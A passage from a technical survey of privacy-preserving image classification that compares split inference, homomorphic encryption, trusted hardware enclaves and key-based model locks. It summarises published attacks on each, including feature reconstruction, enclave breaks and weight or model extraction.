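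These results concern PrivDNN's way of dividing the model and don't show that OptiPrime fails in the same way, but they illustrate how much protection can depend on the client following the protocol. *SIMC 2.0* (2022) aims to protect the weights from a client who may deviate from the protocol in any way, but it still trusts the server to follow it. This makes sense for a commercial service such as a diagnostics company, which has a reputation to protect and whose clients may be anyone with an account.

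### Sending features instead of pixels

In split inference, the client runs the first few layers of the network and sends the resulting features, unencrypted, to the provider, which runs the remaining layers. The method uses no cryptography and is about as fast as an ordinary query. The provider never receives the pixels, but whether this protects the image depends on how much of it remains in the features.

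With vision transformers, the features the client sends usually reveal a great deal about the picture. *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) tested two versions of the standard ViT on ImageNet, one trained to label pictures and one, called MAE, first trained to fill in hidden patches. The client runs between 1 and 11 of the model's 12 blocks and sends the resulting features, one list of numbers per patch. The attacker is a semi-honest provider that tries to rebuild the picture from them. It also has a separate set of pictures with their matching features. In the tests, this set was a quarter of the ImageNet training set, or about 300,000 images.

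Two operations on the patches seemed like they might help. Shuffling the patches before sending them hides their original positions in the image. Dropping or merging some patches was meant to save computing time, but it also gives the provider less information. For example, if the client removes 20 patches after each block, only 116 of the original 196 remain after four blocks.

After shuffling, the features still contained information about where each patch came from, because of the position vectors. In the early layers, even a very simple classifier could identify the original position of nearly every patch. An attack that used this information rebuilt shuffled pictures about as well as unshuffled ones. With an older kind of attack, shuffling lowered the average structural similarity (SSIM) of the rebuilt pictures to the originals from 0.700 to 0.246. But that attack relies on the patches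 being in their usual order, so it would do badly whether or not the information was gone.

Removing patches helped more. Leggio and colleagues chose how many to remove using a score that gives accuracy more weight than privacy. At these settings, classification stayed close to normal, but reconstructions were substantially worse only at the later split points of the ordinary ViT. With MAE, the similarity stayed above 0.5 at every split point. Removing more patches would hide more of the picture but also reduce accuracy further.

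They also tried a defence that removes the position vectors from the client's part of the model and retrains that part to give the same final answers. The stronger version also trains the client's part to make positions hard to guess. The table shows the results with shuffled patches, after the attacker had retrained against the defended model.

| Model and blocks on the client | Similarity, basic defence | Accuracy | Similarity, stronger defence | Accuracy |
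|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, 2 blocks | 0.370 | 78.3% | 0.290 | 71.9% |
| ViT, 8 blocks | 0.355 | 81.3% | 0.211 | 68.4% |
| MAE, 2 blocks | 0.384 | 62.6% | 0.355 | 63.7% |
| MAE, 8 blocks | 0.501 | 72.0% | 0.377 | 71.0% |

For the ordinary ViT, the stronger defence lowers accuracy by 6 to 13 points. It is also hard to say what similarity score would be safe. Sirichotedumrong and Kiya considered one of the scrambling schemes broken at 0.15.

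The result has some bearing on block-wise encryption, because the provider of an encrypted ViT also holds a plain ViT's features in shuffled order, each with its position vector. Leggio and colleagues didn't test that scheme, and their attacker has pictures paired with their features, which a provider without the key would have trouble getting. But their findings are a reason not to rely on the shuffled block order for much protection against a provider that also holds the model.

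### Encrypting only the last step

Alternatively, the client can run the encoder on plain pixels and encrypt the features before sending them. The server then runs only a small predictor under homomorphic encryption. If the predictor is a single linear layer, the server doesn't need to approximate ReLU or use bootstrapping.

Nguyen and colleagues put the encoder on a separate machine between the client and the cloud. A phone sends its picture to this "edge" device, which computes the features, encrypts them and sends them to the cloud. The cloud applies the last layer and returns encrypted scores, which the edge device decrypts. The edge operator therefore sees the picture, the features and the label, and holds the only secret key. They assume that this operator is trustworthy, and their examples are a hospital's or company's own gateway and a local site run by a mobile phone carrier. Trusting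 a hospital's gateway is easy to accept because the hospital already has the X-rays, but a patient might be less willing to let a carrier see them.

Encryption didn't change the accuracy on any of the five datasets. It was 96.64% on CIFAR-10, 92.69% on CIFAR-100 and 85.99% on ImageNet. Classifying an image took about 57 milliseconds for tasks with nine or ten classes and 185 milliseconds for ImageNet's thousand classes. Each query sent and returned about 0.26 MB. The times exclude the upload from the phone to the edge device, and a 10-gigabit cable connected the edge device to the cloud server.

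The hospital's gain is less clear. The edge device does nearly all the computing, and it could apply the last layer without encryption in almost no time. The cloud is needed only if someone wants to hide that layer from the edge operator. Even then, the operator has the rest of the model, which Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task in four of their five tests.

### A public encoder on the client's machine

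Gecko, by Wei and colleagues, removes the trusted middleman. The client downloads a public encoder, runs it locally and encrypts the result with its own key. The encoder must be available to anyone and not adapted by the company to its task, so that it contains nothing proprietary to steal.

The client takes features from about 50 places in the encoder, compresses the features from each place to 2,000 numbers with a fixed random projection, and encrypts the combined list. With ResNet-50 as the encoder, the list has 104,000 numbers. The client's work takes under half a second on an ordinary processor and uses about 1 to 1.4 GB of memory.

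In the main tests, each answer took 0.4 to 2.2 seconds and required at most 10.8 MB of traffic. Six of the tasks used medical images of 128 by 128 pixels, including chest X-rays. The comparison column shows results for an ordinary unencrypted classifier trained on the final features of the same encoder.

| Task | Gecko's accuracy | Ordinary classifier | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 87.66% | 88.62% | 0.43 s |
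| Breast ultrasound | 87.18% | 87.82% | 0.41 s |
| Skin lesions | 78.75% | 78.75% | 0.56 s |
| Organs, CT | 76.28% | 75.94% | 0.60 s |
| Blood cells | 95.73% | 94.94% | 0.58 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.41% | 76.67% | 2.17 s |
| Caltech101, 101 kinds of object | 95.48% | 94.54% | 2.20 s |

Gecko is about as accurate as the ordinary classifier, but both use an encoder that wasn't trained on the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy a company would lose by giving up its own fine-tuned network. The loss could be large. Nguyen and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT scored 92.69% on CIFAR-100, 14 points above Gecko, although some of that difference comes from a stronger type of network.

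### Does a public encoder make the predictor easier to copy?

An attacker can partly copy a model through ordinary queries, and Wei and colleagues examined whether the public encoder makes this easier. Their attacker sends ImageNet pictures to a Caltech101 classifier, receives the probability of every class, and knows everything except the predictor's weights.

After 6,400 queries, the best copy of Gecko reached 85.71% accuracy, compared with 93.11% for a copy of the ordinary classifier. Reusing Gecko's public encoder gave these attackers no advantage over retraining a whole network. Reusing the main part of the encoder gave 83.38%, and reusing the whole encoder, including the projection, gave only 55.81%. However, the best copy may still be accurate enough to be useful.

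Other tests suggest that the choice of features affects how accurate the copies are. When Wei and colleagues used only the encoder's final features, at about the same total size, copies made with 200 to 5,000 queries were 19 to 27 points more accurate. Nguyen and colleagues' system sends features of this kind, though it is the edge operator who sees them. Protecting only some of the private model's neurons, in a design modelled on PrivDNN, raised accuracy even more. After 5,000 queries, copies were 43 to 44 points more accurate than with full protection.

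Much of Gecko's running time and network traffic goes into making copying harder, because accuracy barely changes once the list of features has about 20,000 numbers. Lengthening the list from 2,000 numbers to 104,000 raises the time from about 0.3 seconds to 1.0 and the traffic from 1.3 MB to 10.8 MB.

The test results for a few thousand queries may not hold for a client that can make many more, because the predictor is a single linear layer and therefore easy to learn. The tests also leave out made-up features, which the server couldn't detect because they arrive encrypted.

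### Why the times can't be compared directly

Wei and colleagues compare Gecko, which takes 0.99 seconds on CIFAR-10, with joint protocols that protect a complete ResNet-50 and take 145 and 188 seconds. The accuracies are almost the same, at 93.51% and 93.62%. But Gecko does about 1 million multiplications under encryption, while the joint protocols do about 4.1 billion. Nearly all of the time saved comes from leaving the encoder unprotected rather than from faster cryptography.

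Moving part of the computation to the client makes little difference to the hospital, since the server still sees only ciphertexts. It matters more to the model owner. To use Gecko, a company whose advantage lies in a network it trained on its own X-rays must either publish that network or do without it. Running the whole network under encryption, or on secret shares, keeps all of the weights hidden from the client.

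Running times also depend on the machine. Wei and colleagues measured 644 seconds for Kim and Guyot's fully encrypted ResNet-20, well above the times that other papers report for the same system. Times for fully encrypted networks on larger pictures also vary more than the tests in the previous section suggest. Nguyen and colleagues cite NeuJeans, a 2024 system that ran every layer under encryption and classified ImageNet pictures in 14 seconds with ResNet-18 and 56 seconds with ResNet-50. Both are still far slower than Gecko, but by tens of seconds instead of several minutes.

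## What do trusted hardware enclaves protect, and from whom?

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of the server that the provider's own software can't read. The server decrypts the X-ray only inside the enclave, where the model can work on the unencrypted image at close to normal speed. The hospital's privacy depends on nobody breaking into the enclave.

### How the processor keeps its operator out

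The cloud firm's administrators control the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers. On an ordinary rented server, they can use it to read any customer's memory. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how an enclave prevents this. The processor stops all outside software, including the operating system, from reading or changing the program inside the enclave. It also encrypts what the program stores in the machine's memory, so an administrator who reads it sees ciphertext.

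Intel's SGX, an older kind of enclave, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software runs unchanged, but users must trust more software and more people. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) counts the guest operating system, every application on it and the virtual machine's administrators as trusted. If the diagnostics company's staff can log in to the virtual machine, they can see the X-rays even though the cloud firm can't.

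### Checking the program before sending the image

Remote attestation lets the hospital find out which program is running before it sends anything:

1. The hospital sends the server a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
3. The processor signs both with a secret key that stays in the hardware:

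$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(\text{Hash}(\text{code}),\ \text{nonce})$$

4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. The nonce shows that the server hasn't reused an old attestation.
5. The hospital opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave and sends the X-ray.

If the model runs on a graphics card (GPU), the hospital needs a second report from the card.

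A valid attestation doesn't show that the program is safe. If the program sent a copy of every X-ray to the diagnostics company, the signature would still be valid. The hospital therefore has to read the code or trust an auditor who has, and repeat the check after each update because the hash changes.

### Where the X-ray is readable

The X-ray has to be readable somewhere for the model to process it. The table shows the X-ray's state on Nvidia's last two generations of confidential GPUs, Hopper and Blackwell.

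| Place | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Network between hospital and server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Server's main memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Inside the main processor | Readable | Readable |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's memory | Readable | Encrypted |
| GPU's computing units | Readable | Readable |
| Links between GPUs | Readable | Encrypted |

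*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) describes the unencrypted memory and unencrypted links between GPUs as the H100's main security issues, which the Blackwell generation resolves. The links matter little here, since an ordinary image classifier fits on one GPU. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) explain in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems* that the memory sits in the same package as the chip, with connections so small that an attacker is unlikely to be able to tap them. This is an unproven assumption about what attackers can do with hardware.

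### What the hospital relies on instead of mathematics

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital relies on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Enclaves also use standard ciphers, but Magri and colleagues point out that enclaves give users no cryptographic guarantee, because only the hardware keeps the keys secret. The hospital therefore has to trust the chip makers, the attested program and the physical safety of the server. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave.

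Outsiders have trouble checking the chip makers' work. For *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to reconstruct how the H100's confidential mode works from patents, published driver code and experiments, because most of the design is closed. They couldn't establish for certain which of two security processors on the chip produces the attestation, since one is named in an Nvidia talk and the other in the patents.

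In exchange, the hospital can detect a provider that secretly switches to a cheaper model, if the attestation covers the weights as well as the code. Most of the cryptographic systems above don't offer this.

### Slalom

Early enclaves were too small and slow for image networks. In 2018, Intel's SGX processors had 128 MB of protected memory, while VGG16, a standard image network, took up about 500 MB. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times faster than the enclave. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) split the work so that the enclave could use a GPU in the same machine without exposing the image to the GPU.

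The GPU does the linear layers, which account for nearly all the computation. The enclave hides each layer's input by adding random numbers, and later subtracts their effect from the result. Take the earlier patch with the values 3 and 1 and the weights 2 and 5, again using remainders after division by 100:

1. Before any image arrives, the enclave picks two random numbers, say 45 and 74, and applies the weights to them. This gives $2 \times 45 + 5 \times 74 = 460$, or 60.
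2. When the image arrives, the enclave adds the random numbers to the pixel values and gives the GPU 48 and 75.
3. The GPU applies the weights and returns $2 \times 48 + 5 \times 75 = 471$, or 71.
4. The enclave subtracts 60 and gets 11, the right answer.

The enclave uses each random number only once, so the 48 and 75 reveal nothing about the 3 and 1. It then applies ReLU itself, which is easy because it can read the values. In VGG16, steps like this make up only about 1.5% of the computation.

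The enclave also checks the GPU's work by comparing a secret random combination of the outputs with a value it can calculate quickly from the inputs. For a 50-layer network, the chance that the enclave accepts a wrong result from a malicious GPU is less than 1 in 22 billion.

With both privacy and checking, Slalom processed 10.7 times as many images per second as the enclave alone on VGG16 and 4.1 times as many on a modified MobileNet. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. But these speeds exclude the preparation in step 1, which the enclave must repeat for every image. Slalom was also several times slower than an unprotected GPU. It gives the provider the weights in readable form.

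### Confidential GPUs

Nvidia removed the need for this split by extending the enclave to the GPU, starting with the H100. Yang and colleagues trained six convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with and without the H100's confidential mode. With the mode on, the GPU processed on average 24% fewer images per second in batches of 64 and 7.3% fewer in batches of 1,024.

The calculations hardly slow down. In a wider set of programs, work on the GPU took 0.48% longer on average, but copying data took 5.8 times as long, mostly because the main processor has to encrypt it. This barely matters for a single X-ray, because a 224-by-224 colour image is about 150 kilobytes and takes about 0.05 milliseconds to copy at the 3 gigabytes per second that Yang and colleagues measured.

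Newer hardware can reduce the performance loss. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) report that language models on the B200 lose 1% to 3% of their performance with well-configured software, but 30% to 40% with some standard software. They work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits from low figures, but their comparisons are careful and change only the protection. They didn't measure attestation or start-up time.

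Protection may reduce a GPU's capacity more when a provider uses it for many models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly swapped language models in and out of an H100. The GPU handled 45% to 70% more work without protection, mainly because a protected GPU has to decrypt each model as it loads. A cloud firm serving dozens of small diagnostics companies from one GPU could face the same problem.

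The hospital's task is image classification, which differs somewhat from both training and text generation. But a classifier that normally takes a few milliseconds would probably still take far less than a second on a confidential GPU, compared with minutes under homomorphic encryption.

### TEE.fail and the physical safety of the server

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that broke the protections of recent Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker needs physical access to the server and, for the Intel attacks, control of its operating system. The equipment cost under $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

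Two guarantees failed:

- **Secrecy.** The attack extracted secret keys from inside Intel and AMD enclaves.
- **Attestation.** With a key from an Intel machine that counted as fully trusted and up to date, Chuang and colleagues could sign false attestations for machines with no protection. They also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran GPU programs unprotected.

The attestation failure is worse for the hospital, which could carry out every check correctly and still send its X-rays to a machine whose operator can read them.

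This is partly because these processors encrypt memory without the randomness that semantic security requires. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel changed its earlier design to increase the memory an enclave could protect from 512 MB to 1 TB.

AMD announces no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because it doesn't claim to protect against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same position and has said that no update can change the memory encryption on existing chips.

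Two months before AMD's notice, Nvidia listed protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, including attacks using devices that tap main memory (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). But Nvidia relies on Intel and AMD to encrypt main memory, and they don't promise to withstand such attacks.

The exclusion matters because the cloud provider has physical access to the server. An enclave in a well-guarded data centre can still protect X-rays from remote intruders, other customers and administrators who never touch the machine, but not from a provider determined to see them. Some services now also check that the server is in a known data centre, which helps only if the hospital trusts whoever runs that data centre.

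### Attacks through software

A later attack, Fabricked, needs no physical access. Enclaves are meant to stop a malicious cloud host, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that such a host could use Fabricked to read and change the memory of supposedly protected virtual machines on AMD's server processors. The host could also forge attestations, and the attack worked every time.

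Manufacturers fix many flaws of this kind. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* provides updates for a flaw that a malicious hypervisor could use to disrupt a protected machine. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* provides fixes for an attack that needs physical access, even though AMD considers it out of scope. A hospital should therefore check that an attestation shows up-to-date firmware as well as the right program.

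Side channels are harder to fix. They are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as which parts of memory it uses and when. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that traced such patterns from the host on Intel's protected virtual machines, and AMD's *SNPeek* covers similar research on AMD's own virtual machines. AMD calls the techniques known and out of scope, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. Image classifiers already come close to this, since most perform the same operations on every image, but the software that unpacks a compressed X-ray may behave differently depending on the image.

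### Services in use

Meta, Microsoft and Google are building services for language models on confidential GPUs, according to *OTRO* (2026). How much outsiders can verify depends on what the operator publishes.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone, is unusually open to outside inspection. When Apple introduced the service in 2024, it promised to publish the software for every production version and list each version in a public log. The phone sends a request only to a server whose attestation matches an entry in the log. Researchers can therefore inspect the software that handles people's data, but they can't confirm that the chips work as Apple describes. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service, so a user who distrusts Apple has no independent chip maker to rely on.

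### Protecting the company's model as well

The diagnostics company can use attestation too. It uploads encrypted weights and releases the key only to an enclave that proves it is running an agreed program. The hospital sends its X-ray to the same enclave. The cloud firm then can't read the X-ray, the label or the weights. The hospital receives only the label, and the company sees only what the program sends it.

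This divides secrets better than homomorphic encryption or the encrypted ViT usually does on a rented server. However, both sides have to approve the same program. The company can keep its weights secret, but the hospital or an auditor needs to see the code. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) combines two layers of isolation for parties who distrust each other in this way.

Enclaves can also be placed elsewhere in the system. Nguyen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, an enclave on the edge device in their design, whose operator would otherwise see every picture. *Amulet* (2025) protects a model that runs on the user's own device. It disguises the model so that the device's unprotected GPU can do much of the computation, and takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the model without protection. The image never has to leave the device, but the enclave must protect the model from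 the user, who has physical access to the hardware.

No enclave can stop a client from copying a model through its answers, because the program is supposed to give those out.

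## Is the model itself protected, and from whom?

The diagnostics company needs to protect its model from three parties. A thief may copy the weight file. The cloud firm may read the model or run it for its own customers. A client may send enough films to train a copy on the model's answers. Methods that stop one of these parties often don't stop the other two.

Encrypting the ViT mainly controls who can use it and does little to keep its weights secret. The owner changes only the patch and position embeddings to fit the key. In ViT-B/16, a common size with 86 million weights, these embeddings hold about 740,000, or under 1%. Anyone who gets the model file can read the other weights.

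### Right key, wrong key, no key

In 2023, Kiya and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 whether an encrypted model is usable without the right key. The model classified 99.03% of images correctly when they were scrambled with the right key, but only 9.06% of plain images, which is about what guessing gives with ten classes. Accuracy was also low with 100 random wrong keys. Kiya and colleagues reported the same tests in the 2022 paper, where they counted about $2^{8237}$ possible keys and concluded that random guessing won't find the right one.

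The lock prevents both a thief and the cloud provider from usefully running the model on their own pictures without the key. But the clients hold the key, and any client who passes it on defeats the lock. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025), which describes another kind of lock, acknowledges that no scheme with a key can guarantee security once the key leaks. It suggests monitoring for unusual patterns of use, as banks do.

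*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) gives two reasons not to just encrypt the weight file with AES. The first, that decrypting millions of weights takes too much computation, is weak because modern processors can decrypt a file of this size in about a second. The better reason is that the model has to be decrypted before anyone can run it, and a thief can then copy it.

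### The 2021 lock for convolutional networks

*A protection method of trained CNN model with a secret key* (Maungmaung and Kiya, 2021) describes an earlier lock for ordinary convolutional networks. The owner scrambles every training image with one key, so the trained network needs images scrambled the same way. Maungmaung and Kiya are the same two people cited as AprilPyone and Kiya. The scrambling is meant to control who can use the model and need not hide the picture.

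The preprint *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021) tests pixel shuffling, inversion, and an operation that replaces some pixel values with encrypted numbers. On CIFAR-10, an unprotected network scored 95.45%. The wrong-key figures are averages over 1,000 random keys.

| Scrambling | Right key | Wrong keys | Plain images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling in 4-by-4 blocks | 92.58% | 20.23% | 27.77% |
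| Inversion in 4-by-4 blocks | 93.41% | 12.67% | 12.17% |
| All three operations in 4-by-4 blocks | 90.50% | 10.60% | 13.10% |
| Inversion in 16-by-16 blocks | 92.68% | 88.27% | 89.00% |

The last lock barely works, even though it has $2^{768}$ possible keys and inversion in small blocks has only $2^{48}$. The same lock worked well on ImageNet's larger images, with 70.19% accuracy under the right key and 0.97% under wrong ones. Shuffling in 2-by-2 blocks did badly there, since wrong keys still gave 46.57% accuracy. An owner would therefore have to test a lock on images like the ones the model will classify.

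Locking the model with a key does not protect it from the provider. AprilPyone and Kiya point out that the key has to be stored wherever the model runs, for example with the service provider. The lock protects the model from someone who obtains the weights but not the key.

### What random keys leave untested

Tests with random keys don't show how well a nearly correct key would work, because a random key is almost entirely wrong. If someone reorders 768 values at random, on average only one lands in its correct place. In *IDEA* (2024), which uses a different lock with a 1,024-bit key, one wrong bit lowered accuracy by only about 4%, and it took 13 wrong bits to lower it by more than 40%. Guessing the whole key is still infeasible, but an attacker with a partly correct key can recover some of the model's accuracy.

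A thief with the model and some labelled images can measure how well any key works. AprilPyone and Kiya simulated one thief who uses such measurements to estimate the key, and another who ignores the key and retrains the stolen network on a few labelled images. Their 2021 follow-up shuffles the network's feature maps (the grids of numbers that pass from layer to layer). All its results are for CIFAR-10.

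| Where the shuffle is | Possible keys | Right key | Random wrong keys | Estimated key | Retrained on 100 images | Retrained on 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 256! | 94.83% | 10.74% | 20.17% | 18.47% | 69.42% |
| Layer group 1 | 256! | 95.38% | 9.64% | 16.35% | 22.37% | 78.54% |
| Layer group 2 | 512! | 95.16% | 10.64% | 23.58% | 21.75% | 74.94% |
| Layer group 3 | 1024! | 95.39% | 10.16% | 50.13% | 20.84% | 80.99% |
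| Layer group 4 | 2048! | 95.21% | 11.36% | 89.30% | 87.43% | 94.63% |

All five protection methods pass the random-key test about equally well, but the one with the most possible keys, 2048! or roughly $2^{19,600}$, is the easiest to defeat. AprilPyone and Kiya gave the attacker who estimated the key information about where the shuffle was, which a real attacker might lack, but the attacker who retrained the model didn't need it.

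In the image-scrambling version, stolen networks retrained with a wrong key on 10,000 images reached between 83% and 87% accuracy. Maungmaung and Kiya consider the protection robust because the right key gives higher accuracy. But they don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the same 10,000 images, so it is unclear how much the thief gained by stealing the network.

Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, includes that comparison. This lock multiplies a secret signal into the network's intermediate values and trains the network to put everything else in an extra "reject" class. On CIFAR-10, a small ViT rejected every image that came with a wrong key, though accuracy with a right key was only 75.5%. On MNIST, Yan then retrained a stolen network without the key:

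| Labelled images | Stolen network, retrained | New network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.9% | 64.8% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 72.3% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | 93.4% |
| 5,000 | 99.1% | 96.9% |

Five examples per digit were enough to remove the lock almost completely. MNIST is a very easy dataset, so unlocking a model for chest X-rays would probably take more examples. Still, the result shows that a thief may be able to reuse nearly everything a network has learned, even if the network rejects every wrong key.

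Some locks may resist attack better. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) reports that retraining one locked language model worked about as well as fine-tuning a comparable model from the beginning, so stealing the locked model gave little advantage. It also warns that adding noise to the weights is an attack that needs far fewer resources, and that owners must choose the settings with this in mind.

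Kiya and colleagues report no key-estimation or retraining attacks on the encrypted ViT. Omitting retraining is more worrying, because a thief has over 99% of the weights unchanged. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) explains that later fine-tuning weakens many locks by shifting the locked weights. The encrypted ViT avoids this problem because its owner can fine-tune the plain model and encrypt it again.

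Watermarks, an older kind of protection, help an owner prove that a suspected model is a stolen copy, but they don't stop the copy from working normally.

### When the server owns the model, and when it only hosts it

*Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* describes the standard setting for two-party protocols as one in which the server trained the model itself and must hide the weights from the client. Most homomorphic encryption systems also assume this.

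The model's weights stay readable on the server. If the company that owns the model rents that server from a cloud firm, the cloud firm can read the weights, though it can't read the hospital's encrypted X-ray.

| Method | Thief with the stored file | Provider | Client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted ViT | Can read most weights, but gets poor answers without the key | The same | Holds the key and receives answers |
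| Homomorphic encryption or two-party protocol on the owner's server | Can read and use the model, unless the disk is encrypted | No separate provider | Receives only answers, if it follows the protocol |
| The same on a rented server | The same | Can read and use the model | The same |
| Enclave on a rented server | Has an encrypted file | Can't read the model unless it breaks the enclave | Receives only answers |

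### Clients who break the protocol

In the usual hybrid protocols, the model's weights are protected only if the client follows the protocol. The client and server hold shares of every intermediate value, so a client that alters its shares can change what the network computes and learn about the weights from how the answer changes.

*Muse*, a 2021 paper by Lehmkuhl and colleagues, shows that a malicious client can learn the weights with 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only ordinary answers. The *Muse* attack needs the network's scores. *SEEK*, by Chen and Fan (2022), presents an attack that needs only the predicted label and works on networks of any depth. On ResNet-18, it recovers each weight with fewer than 50 queries on average and an average error below 0.03%.

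Copying all 11.7 million weights of ResNet-18 would take about half a billion queries. At 2.9 seconds each, the speed Yu and colleagues reached on this network, the queries would take roughly 46 years if run one after another. The attack that uses scores is a more practical threat because, by Chen and Fan's comparison, it needs only about one query for every ten weights in a model with ten classes.

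Encryption also makes a dishonest client harder to detect. Chen and Fan note that semantic security, which keeps the server from learning about the client's values, also keeps it from noticing that the client has changed them. A company that receives unencrypted X-rays could spot queries that don't look like X-rays. With encrypted queries, it can see how many arrive and from which account, but not what they contain. None of these papers measures how much harder this makes it to catch someone copying a model.

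*Muse* describes a protocol that withstands malicious clients. Chandran, Gupta and colleagues later developed SIMC, which aims for the same protection with about as much overhead as a semi-honest protocol. According to Chen and Fan, the gap in overhead between the two kinds of protocol was already narrowing in 2022.

### Hiding weights by shuffling the outputs

Some newer systems avoid the slow protocol for ReLU by having the client compute it. The server applies each linear layer to encrypted data, and the client decrypts the result, applies ReLU and encrypts the values again for the next layer. But the client then sees every layer's output and could work out the weights. One such system, SAFHIRE, therefore has the server secretly shuffle each layer's outputs before returning them.

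Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, show that this doesn't keep the weights confidential. Their attack makes three assumptions:

- The client sees the shuffled outputs of a linear layer, with some noise.
- The noise is small enough for the client to decrypt correctly, which the system needs in order to work at all.
- The client may send any inputs it likes, as SAFHIRE's own security assumptions allow.

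For each input to a layer, the client then learns the exact weights attached to it, but not which output each weight leads to. If the weights were 5, $-2$ and 7, the client would learn that they are $-2$, 5 and 7 in some order. When a layer adds constants, the client learns the weights with the constants already added.

Kim and Lee recovered this information without error from all 21 linear layers of a ResNet-20, which has 0.27 million weights. They used 5,712 queries, about one for every 47 weights, and ran the attack on real encrypted exchanges. In simulations, the attack also worked on every convolutional layer of eight standard ImageNet networks and on 37 linear layers of ViT-B/16. The ViT result is for a model running in a system like SAFHIRE and doesn't apply to the encrypted ViT of Kiya and colleagues, whose clients never see intermediate values.

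The client doesn't get a working copy, because the order of the weights is missing. SAFHIRE's designers had considered this kind of leak harmless. Kim and Lee disagree, and they have strong evidence that the leaked values can identify a model. Using those values, they told 20 ResNet-20 models apart in all 190 pairs, although the models differed only in their random starting points. They also matched 15 fine-tuned models to the right parent every time. A rival could use the leak to find out whose model a service is built on.

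The evidence that the leak helps someone copy the model is weaker. Kim and Lee trained copies on the answers to 5,000 ordinary queries. Adding the leaked information raised the copies' accuracy from 71.58% to 74.66%. But information from an unrelated model raised it to 74.02%, so most of the gain came from knowing what such networks generally look like.

SAFHIRE relied on differential privacy, using the noise and the shuffle together to limit what a client could learn. Kim and Lee explain that differential privacy makes it hard to distinguish two inputs to the same model, whereas the client wants to distinguish two models. The noise is also too small to provide that guarantee.

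Adding more noise doesn't protect the model until there is enough to make the classifier much less accurate. At 100 times the limit for correct decryption, all 20 models were still identifiable, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%. At 1,000 times the limit, identification fell to chance, but accuracy dropped to 59.0%. A new shuffle for each query made no difference to the recovery either.

Other systems with secret permutations, such as STIP and Centaur, avoid this attack because they don't show the client intermediate results. Joint protocols like GAZELLE and Delphi also avoid it, but they need more network traffic.

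### Copying a model from its ordinary answers

A client can also copy a model without breaking any rules. In a one-layer network, each exact score gives the client an equation in the weights, so enough scores determine the weights. Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2016 that prediction services could be copied. Their attacks worked on networks up to two or three layers deep, according to Chen and Fan's comparison.

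An attacker can't recover the exact original weights this way, because a network's neurons can be rearranged without changing its answers. At best, the attacker gets different weights that always give the same answers. Even that takes a lot of work for deeper networks. Kim and Lee report that a 2020 attack of this kind needed between about 370,000 and 3 million queries for networks with 4,000 to 100,000 weights.

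Most rivals would be satisfied with a copy that is nearly as accurate. They can make one by training a new network on the model's answers, which works for models of any depth and often takes fewer queries than the model has weights. In Kim and Lee's 2026 tests, the original ResNet-20 scored 82.92%, while copies scored 47.21% with the smallest number of queries and 71.58% with 5,000.

Those copies started from random weights. An attacker can instead start from a good public network. Wei and colleagues treat this as a risk that any prediction service already faces. Attackers may also need less than these tests gave them. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists attacks that start without any real data and others that see only labels.

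This threat is the same whether the image is sent in plain form, scrambled or under homomorphic encryption, because the client always receives the answer. With the encrypted ViT, however, only someone with the key can send useful queries.

### What answers reveal about the training images

The model's answers can also reveal whose X-rays it was trained on. A network often gives higher confidence scores to images from its training set, so someone who has a patient's X-ray can attempt membership inference by submitting it and checking whether the confidence is unusually high.

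In model inversion, the attacker instead tries to work out what the training images looked like. Kiya and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart that does this using a model's confidence scores. The danger depends on the classes. If each class is one person, as in face recognition, a typical image of the class may resemble that person, but a typical image of "pneumonia" blends many patients and would probably identify none of them.

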